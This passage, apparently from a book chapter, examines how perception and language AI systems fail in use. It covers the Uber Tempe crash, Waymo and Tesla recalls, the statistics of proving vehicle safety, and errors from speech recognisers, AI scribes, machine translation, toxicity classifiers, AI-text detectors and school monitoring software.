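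Errors that come and go can therefore do more harm than a larger number of consecutive errors. Suppose two detectors process the same five-second video of a pedestrian, at ten frames a second, and the tracker starts afresh whenever the label changes. The first detector labels her a bicycle for one second and then a pedestrian for the other four, so 80% of its labels are right. The second labels her a bicycle in every tenth frame, so 90% of its labels are right. The first detector gives the tracker an unbroken four-second record of her movements, while the second never gives it a full second. The second detector would still score better on metrics such as mean average precision, because they are based on each frame separately.

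Uber's tracker discarded an object's earlier positions when the classifier changed its label. A tracker could keep them instead, since a new label doesn't change where the object has been.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about 10 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The street lights were on and the road was dry. The table uses data the car recorded, as given in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

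| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
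| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash and the software never lost track of her for long, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, the software could no longer use her tracking history and predicted that she would stay still. When a label lasted, it predicted that she would follow her lane, as a vehicle or bicycle usually does. Neither prediction had her crossing into the car's path. The NTSB found that the design did not account for people who cross outside a crosswalk, though the software could in principle have predicted such a crossing for someone it had steadily labelled a pedestrian.

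At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the unknown object. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, which was that avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a faster build-up of braking than the software allowed. The software then delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The concern was reasonable, since other drivers had run into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, although the NTSB does not report how many of these followed needless braking.

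After that second, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown, because its rules did not allow hard braking just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing the one-second delay, which gets most of the attention in accounts of the crash, would not have been enough to prevent the impact. Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and had only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had braked at once under this limit, it would still have hit the pedestrian at over 30 mph. Under the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted later, the same calculation gives an impact speed under 25 mph. The car lost more time in the four seconds before the emergency, when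 its software did not predict any need to slow down for her.

Uber relied on a human operator to step in. She had looked down towards her phone 23 times in the last three minutes, and six seconds before impact she looked down again for five seconds. The car sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but Uber had left emergency braking entirely to a person with little to do.

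The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them, usually because braking gave her time to get clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have avoided fewer collisions.

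After the crash, Uber made its software keep an object's past positions when the label changed, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It then ran the new software on the sensor recordings from Tempe. According to the NTSB, Uber found that the software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because engineers had studied this recording before they changed the software, which makes the test similar to testing a model on its training data.

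### Buses and blinding sunlight

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began to drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The cars had usually detected the bus. They stopped or slowed for it and then set off again too early, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall notice filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator.

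The fault came from a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. An older feature moves a Waymo car out of the way if it is blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

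*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the violations continued after the recall and that the Austin school district had documented 23 by late January 2026. One had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the red lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles.

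On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the 2025 update had worked, because most of the incidents came after it (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The NTSB gives no probable cause in its preliminary account.

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and brakes while a human driver watches the road. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to drop radar in 2021 and added software to detect when the cameras could not see well. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust or fog. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and gave no warning or gave one only immediately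 before impact.

Cameras, like human eyes, will sometimes be blinded. It is more serious that the system often failed to detect that its view was poor, because a driver who gets no warning has no special reason to take over. The satellite image models similarly stayed confident under cloud. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that an update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also thinks that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

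In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, a step that typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The regulator was still collecting evidence on 2 July, when it sent Tesla a request for information (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

### How many miles without a death?

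Individual crashes show how a system can fail but not how often. The obvious way to measure that is to drive a long way and count. As with the weapons scanners, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is now the chance of a fatal crash in each mile and *n* is the number of miles, assumed to be independent. To find the highest *p* that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

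$$n\,\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied it to driving, using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years. The US rate varies from year to year, and at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles the company would need 250 million miles.

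Even hundreds of thousands of miles without a death can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Before the crash in Tempe, Uber's fleet had driven its 11.2-mile test route there about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. If there had been no deaths in those miles, the upper bound on the fleet's death rate would still have been one per 187,000 miles, about 490 times the human rate.

Even a safe car could easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the average driver has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car twice as safe has a 22% chance. If one death occurs, the distance needed for the same conclusion rises to about 435 million miles, and after two deaths to about 580 million. Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes even more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if a car really is 20% safer, it would have to drive about 11 billion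 miles for a good chance of demonstrating the difference.

Less severe events are more common, so a company can measure their rate in fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. To show that its cars do no worse than that, a company needs only 3.9 million miles without an injury. But a low injury rate implies a low death rate only if a fixed share of injuries are fatal. A car could avoid low-speed bumps very well and still have a rare fault that kills people on fast roads.

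These calculations assume that the car stays the same. Waymo's faulty release reached most of its cars in mid-September 2025, and the replacement began to arrive on 5 November. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week that autumn, so the release covered roughly 14 million miles. If only miles on the current software counted, then even with no deaths over that distance, the true death rate could still be as high as 21 per 100 million miles, about 20 times the human rate. Every release would be replaced before it had driven enough miles to show that it was safe.

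Miles driven before an update are still some evidence of how safe the new version is, because most of the software does not change. Companies replay recorded drives through each new version and run it in simulation before release. If it does as well as its predecessor in millions of replayed situations, some of the earlier record applies to it. But the school bus fault arose from the combination of a new prediction method and an old feature that had worked until then, so the earlier miles were not reliable evidence even for the unchanged part. How much the earlier miles count depends on how well the tests compare the two versions, and those tests have to include situations in which the changed part affects the others.

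### Waymo's record

Waymo has driven far more driverless miles than Uber ever did, passing 100 million in July 2025 according to NHTSA. The most detailed published comparison with human drivers, by Waymo's own researchers (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They estimated human crash rates in the same areas from police records, adjusting for the streets where Waymo drives and for unreported crashes. Compared with these human rates, Waymo's cars were in 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. The last figure is based on very few crashes, and its confidence interval runs from 39% to 99%.

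In December 2025 Waymo was still claiming twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). This is equivalent to the 92% reduction cited earlier.

Critics object that Waymo employees did the analysis and that the mileage comes from the company, although the crash reports are public. They also object to the comparison with the average human driver, because that average includes drunk drivers, exhausted ones and people in old cars without automatic braking. Perhaps a company should have to beat a sober driver in a new car. That stricter comparison would reduce the benefit but not eliminate it. If careful drivers in modern cars had half the average rate of pedestrian injury crashes, Waymo's reduction would shrink from 92% to 84%. The results may not hold in snow or on freeways,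 since almost all of the miles were on city streets in places with mild winters.

Comparing a single crash with what a human driver would have done also depends on the choice of baseline. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school, causing minor injuries. Waymo says that the car detected her at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6, and that its model of an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14, Blad reports. If so, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy that the modelled driver would have. But the modelled driver starts at the same speed and position as the car, and a careful driver might have gone slower than 17 mph past a school at drop-off time, with children and a crossing guard in view. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given where it was.

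The strongest objection is that companies have driven too few miles to know their cars' fatality rate, as Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued for years. At the human rate, 56.7 million miles would result in about 0.6 deaths, so a record of zero or one death hardly helps to distinguish a very safe car from an average one. Deaths are also awkward to count. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. A fair comparison has to treat crashes like this, where the stopped car was not at fault, the same way for the fleet and for the human baseline.

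There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average drivers on the streets they serve, as measured by injuries. That evidence covers the whole vehicle, including its maps, remote assistants and cautious speeds, so we can infer little from it about how well the detector alone would do in another company's car.

### Engineering a car that can miss things

Road miles alone cannot show in time that a car sees well enough, so engineers also try to show that a single perception error will not cause a crash. The oldest method is redundancy. If a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. If the lidar instead misses a tenth of the pedestrians that the camera misses, perhaps because both struggle in fog, the combined rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times worse. Designers therefore prefer sensors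 that fail for different reasons. For example, Tesla's cameras are all vulnerable to glare, but radar is not.

More sensors do not help with an error in the software that processes their readings. In Tempe, radar and lidar both detected Herzberg in time, but all the readings went to the same tracking and prediction software. Volvo's emergency braking would have been better protection than a second lidar because it had its own sensors, its own software and a simple rule for when to brake.

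Companies can also limit the conditions in which a car drives itself. Uber allowed its cars to do so only on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph and not in heavy rain or snow. The software enforced the map, while the operator had to judge the weather. Such limits help only if the car can handle the conditions that are still allowed, and a city street at night includes people who cross where they shouldn't. Companies can tighten the limits when they find a fault. In 2026 Waymo restricted freeway driving after its cars mishandled construction zones, sometimes because they failed to recognise them, NHTSA reports. The restriction gave engineers time to look for the causes. A car must also respond correctly to what it detects. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that might detect a flooded lane on a fast road and slow down, but not stop.

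#### Perception contracts

Engineers can calculate how a car will respond to a given distance reading much more easily than they can describe what a neural network will output for every possible picture. A perception contract separates the two problems. It states, for each true situation, which outputs of the perception system are acceptable. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give two conditions. If *x* is the true state of the car and its surroundings, *e* the weather and light, *h* the perception system and *M*(*x*) the set of acceptable outputs, the first condition is conformance:

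$$h(x,e) \in M(x)$$

The second is correctness. The controller *g* turns an output into steering and braking, and *f* gives the state that results. Whichever acceptable output the controller receives, the car has to stay within a set *R* of safe states:

$$f\bigl(x,\,g(M(x))\bigr) \subseteq R$$

Suppose a car needs a gap of 25 metres to stop behind a slower one, and its controller brakes when the estimated gap falls to 30. If the contract allows errors of up to 10%, the true gap when braking starts is at least 30 ÷ 1.1, or 27 metres, and the car is safe. If fog raises the possible error to 30%, braking may start at 23 metres, which is too late. Engineers can work out from the contract that this controller needs a better sensor, an earlier braking point or a ban on driving in fog. They could not work this out from average accuracy, because it doesn't show which errors matter.

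A moving car has only a reading of the gap, not its true size, so Miao and colleagues applied the contract in reverse. From each reading, their method estimates all the true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest. With errors of up to 10%, a reading of 33 metres could mean a true gap of 30, so the car would brake. They tested the method in a simulator with a camera-based cruise control system in various kinds of weather. The original system had become unsafe in 45 scenarios, and the correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, or 73%. Scenarios took only 2.8% longer on average, so the improvement did not come from driving much more slowly.

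They attribute the other 12 failures to conformance, because the estimated range did not always contain the true value. Researchers can prove correctness mathematically, but they must check conformance on data. An unfamiliar kind of fog can therefore invalidate the contract, as it can any other test result.

#### Standards and safety cases

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. But the Uber car reported no sensor or system failure on its last trip. Most of what went wrong followed from its design, which left out people crossing outside crosswalks, even though that situation was foreseeable. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers "the safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. It sorts driving situations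 by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazards by redesigning the system or limiting its use, and search for unknown ones with simulation and road tests.

The American safety organisation UL first published the standard UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, in 2020. It calls for a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for every claim. A company might claim that its car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out at night, and divide this into claims about detection range, tracking, braking distance and what happens when a camera fails. A reviewer can then challenge each claim. To make such a case, Uber would have had to explain in writing why an operator would notice a hazard in time, and the glances recorded by its own cabin camera would have been evidence against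 that explanation.

UL 4600 sets no minimum number of miles and no passing score. This makes it suitable for many designs, but it is also the standard's main weakness, because the company writes its own safety case, and a persuasive one can rest on poor evidence. No US federal rule requires a safety case. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and NHTSA (2020) acknowledged the recommendation in its reply. By contrast, makers of many medical devices need regulators' approval before they can sell them.

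Under the standard, companies should also keep checking their claims while the cars are in use, with indicators such as how often a car brakes too late or breaks a traffic rule. Waymo found its school bus fault this way. According to NHTSA, its engineers were investigating a rise in the rate at which cars passed stopped buses in October 2025, and they traced it to the August release. The first known case was on 22 September, so at two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 12 million miles between that case and the first cars getting the update.

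## What goes wrong when speech recognition, translation and text classifiers are relied on?

Speech recognition and translation systems can produce wrong sentences that read as well as correct ones. Text classifiers attach labels such as "toxic" or "threat", which can get a post deleted or a pupil arrested.

### How a machine writes a sentence

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, first cuts a recording into overlapping slices of 25 milliseconds and measures how much energy each slice contains at different pitches. An encoder network turns these measurements into vectors that summarise the sound. A decoder network then writes the transcript one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token it knows, based on the sound *x* and the tokens it has already written, so the probability of a whole transcript is

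$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x,\ y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Most translation systems work the same way, except that *x* is a sentence in another language. Developers train them on sentences that people have translated. Millions of these exist for English and Spanish, but far fewer for English and Somali.

Training also teaches the decoder which words tend to follow which. This is largely why modern transcripts read so well, but it can also cause errors when the sound is unclear. Suppose a patient mumbles either "can" or "can't" and, based on the sound alone, "can't" is more likely by three to two. If "can" is three times as common as "can't" at that point in the training text, the combined odds are 2 × 3 to 3 × 1, or two to one for "can". The system writes "can", and the transcript doesn't mark the word as doubtful.

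The system also uses each token it produces as input for the next, so one wrong word can lead to others that fit it. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) argues that this makes the system more prone to invent text.

Some errors are so obvious that no cardiologist would act on them. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes software that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", which is Dutch for plant care.

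### One missing "not"

A transcript with a higher word error rate can be safer. Suppose a doctor says, "She should not stop taking the blue tablets before her operation on Friday." If a speech recogniser drops only "not", the error rate is 7.7%, but the patient's record will contain the opposite instruction. Dropping "the", "her" and "on" instead would raise the error rate to 23% but leave the instruction intact.

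A missing "not" barely changes the word error rate for a whole consultation. In 1,500 words it adds less than 0.07 percentage points, while a recogniser with a 5% word error rate makes 75 errors, most of them harmless.

Negations do get lost in practice. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a case collected by Healthwatch England, which represents patients. A scan had shown "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, but an AI tool recorded that the patient had demyelination.

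### Whose speech gets misheard

The best-known test of speech recognition across groups, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), is now old. It tested five commercial systems on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. These averages understate how often a transcript was useless. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the systems got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of samples from Black speakers, compared with fewer than 2% from white speakers.

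The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so unfamiliar grammar or vocabulary could not explain it. The systems were worse at recognising Black speakers' pronunciation, probably because their training recordings included too few Black speakers.

Developers have replaced all five systems since then, so the 2020 figures are not current. But newer products still do worse for some people. TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* describes a test of 11 medical note-taking tools. The tools performed less consistently than human clinicians when there was background noise, or when speakers wore face masks or were not native English speakers.

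### Sentences nobody said

A speech recogniser can also invent whole sentences that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) report running 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in spring 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented text in 187 of the recordings, or 1.4%. One speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and the transcript went on to describe a blood-soaked stroller. Other transcripts contained made-up names and illnesses, or ended with "Thank you for watching!"

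The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful, most often because they added violence or sex or stereotyped a group of people. They assessed the text and did not look for people who had come to harm. But speech recognisers also transcribe prison phone calls and doctors' appointments, where an invented sentence could enter an official record.

The true rate was probably higher than 1.4%. The researchers ran each recording twice and looked for differences, so they missed any invented text that came out the same both times.

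Invented text was more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the others (1.2%). Silence or background noise made up 41% of the recordings of speakers with aphasia, compared with 15% for the others, and longer pauses were associated with more invented text. When there is no speech to constrain the decoder, it can still produce text based on which words usually follow which. The study found no significant difference by race, but only 27 speakers were African American. Its estimate is compatible with their odds of an invented passage being anywhere from about a third to more than double those of white speakers.

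If each of the 187 invented passages added 15 words, together they would have raised the overall word error rate by only about 1.5 points, and scattered mistakes with "a" and "the" would raise it by the same amount.

When the researchers ran the 187 recordings through Whisper again in December 2023, it invented text for only 12 of them. Chance cannot explain a drop that large, since Whisper had invented text for 125 of them in both of the spring runs. Rival systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others invented nothing on the same recordings, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. However, they had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them, which favoured its rivals.

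Later tests found the same problem in other developers' recognisers. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested three newer ones on recordings of pure noise, and they produced text for 25% to 29% of the files. Whisper's large-v3 version still produced text for 40.3% of the clips without speech in a 2025 experiment cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). In another test the figure was 86.9%, so the rate depends heavily on which sounds the testers choose.

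That higher figure comes from Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. They found that they could use the encoder's activations to detect when Whisper is likely to invent something. By shifting those activations, they cut the rate from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* reports a reduction of over 80% with no loss of accuracy. A cruder remedy, from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), is to list the phrases that Whisper most often invents and remove them. This catches common phrases such as "Thank you for watching!" but misses unusual inventions such as a blood-soaked stroller.

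Other developers have trained their own recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that this can pass on Whisper's defects. But Distil-Whisper, which was trained this way, is less prone than Whisper to invent text in long recordings, according to *Calm-Whisper*.

### Medical notes

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. A speech recogniser produces a transcript and a language model summarises it, so a note can be wrong even if the transcript is perfect. *The Third Listener* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a mock consultation in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace. One scribe's note recorded that the splint had been applied.

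At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and checked 356 of the drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of the checked drafts left out something the doctor would have included and 11.5% contained invented information. It also found that 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. Examples include a diagnosis of diabetes for a patient who didn't have it and an instruction to start aspirin that the doctor never gave. If the checked drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts had errors this serious.

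Doctors are supposed to correct the drafts, but in the 960 notes that had editing data, they left 14.9% unchanged. That doesn't prove they failed to read those drafts, since two thirds of the drafts that were checked had no reported problem.

Small error rates per sentence add up over a whole note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences in which 1.47% were invented, and 44% of those could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. If errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have an 18% chance of containing at least one invented sentence that could affect care.

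Ontario's government approved 20 AI scribes for doctors to buy after giving each vendor the same two simulated recordings. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), nine scribes fabricated information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. A presence in Ontario counted for 30% of a vendor's score and the accuracy of its notes for 4%, so a vendor could score zero on accuracy and still be approved.

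Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients* reports the responsible minister's reply that these errors arose in testing and not in doctors' offices. This is true but not very reassuring, because about 5,000 doctors in the province use AI scribes. The vendors also produced their test notes unsupervised, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. A better defence, which the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) records from a meeting on the audit, is that the tools are changing quickly and the findings cover only those available up to summer 2025.

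AI scribes have benefits, but they save less time than many users believe. The strongest evidence is a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, which randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to neither. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that one scribe, Nabla, cut note-writing time by 9.5% compared with the control group, while Microsoft's DAX made no significant difference. Doctors with either scribe reported less burnout and a lighter workload. They used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which probably diluted the effects.

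A larger study, without random assignment, compared more than 1,800 users of AI scribes with 6,770 other clinicians at five US hospitals. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that users spent 16 fewer minutes a day (10%) on documentation, but just as much time on records after hours. In another pilot, described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most doctors said they saved hours a week, while the software's logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day.

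The main benefit may be less burnout rather than saved time. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days, and they said they could give patients more attention. That study had no control group, but the result fits the Los Angeles trial. However, the tools' drafts are somewhat worse than clinicians' own notes. In the test of 11 tools, raters who didn't know who had written each note gave the clinicians' notes higher scores.

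### Translation in hospitals

Parents who take a child home from hospital need written instructions they can read. A professional translation often takes several days, while a machine can produce one in seconds. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) tested whether machine translation was good enough. They divided 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families into 148 sections, and had each section translated by both Microsoft's translation system and professional translators. Other translators then graded the results without knowing which were which. The table gives the share of sections with an error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

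| Language | Machine | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

One translation changed a warning to expect "changes in sensation" after surgery to "changes in poetry", which a parent would probably recognise as a mistake. Another omitted the instruction to give a child rescue medication, and a parent who can't read the English has no way to notice the omission.

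The professionals' error rates were also surprisingly high, with at least one such error in 59% of their complete Chinese instructions, compared with 88% of the machine's. The graders assessed possible harm but did not follow patients, so nobody knows how many of these errors would have affected a child's care.

These results support using machine translation for Spanish, at least when the alternative is to send a family home with English instructions. They also show that a hospital should not hand out this system's Somali translations unchecked. The hospital could not train the Somali model further on its own documents because Microsoft had not enabled that option. US rules already require human review of machine translations when accuracy is essential.

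General-purpose models may narrow the gap. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* compared three tools on Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. ChatGPT-4 produced no harmful translations, while Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful ones in two categories. Most differences in overall scores were not statistically significant, and all three tools mistranslated medical terms and abbreviations. ChatGPT-4 is now old, so newer models may well do better, but a hospital would need to test them in each language.

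### Translation in asylum and police cases

In an asylum case, a small translation error can make an applicant seem dishonest. The news site Rest of World reported in 2023 on a Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan. She had told US officials in interviews that she went through an event alone, but her written statement seemed to say that others were with her. A court rejected her claim because of the discrepancy. A human translator later found that a translation tool had changed "I" to "we" in the statement. Both versions were grammatical, and the judge had no reason to suspect the software.

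Police have made similar mistakes. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker who had posted a photograph of himself next to a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". According to press reports at the time, no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. Police released him after a few hours.

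### Dialect and toxicity

Websites with more posts than moderators can read use classifiers to find the abusive ones. The annotators who label the training posts often don't know who wrote a post or to whom. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that annotators of widely used training sets had more often marked posts as offensive if they contained features of African American English, including words that are harmless between friends. Classifiers trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to label a post as offensive if its author was African American.

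The researchers got better labels by changing the instructions to tell annotators which dialect a post was probably in. The annotators then marked fewer of the African American English posts as offensive. More training data labelled under the old instructions would have taught the classifier the same bias more precisely.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Many detectors of AI-written text rely on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the *n* words of a text the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, then

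$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

A text in which every word had a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Language models tend to produce likely words, so their texts have low perplexity. But people who write in a second language also tend to use common words and simple constructions.

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors of AI-written text on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share labelled AI-written fell to about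 12%.

Newer detectors are much better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared three commercial detectors and an open one. The best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. The 2023 result therefore no longer describes the best products, although a school may be using a worse one.

If students wrote 10% of essays with AI and a detector caught 90% of these, a false positive rate of 61% would mean that only 14% of the accused students were guilty. At a rate of 1%, 91% would be guilty. Even so, Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023 after calculating that a 1% rate would have meant about 750 false accusations among the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before. A teacher can lower the risk of a false accusation by asking for earlier drafts, which are evidence that doesn't depend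 on how predictable a student's prose is.

### Scanning pupils' messages

Thousands of US school districts use software that scans what pupils write on school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. One of the largest products, Gaggle, serves about 1,500 districts, according to Newsday. Vendors rarely publish their false alarm rates, but the Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and that officials judged almost two thirds of them to be of no concern. Over 200 came from homework. The software also deleted photography students' pictures after wrongly detecting nudity.

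A precision of about one third is far better than that of the weapons scanners in Baltimore's schools. It would be acceptable if each alert only led to a talk with a counsellor, but it is much harder to accept when an alert brings the police. In Tennessee in 2023, classmates teased a 13-year-old girl about her tan and called her Mexican, and she replied in a school chat with a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle flagged the message. Police arrested her that morning, and she spent the night in a cell. The software had not misread her words, but the alert could not establish whether she meant them. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as a "teachable moment".

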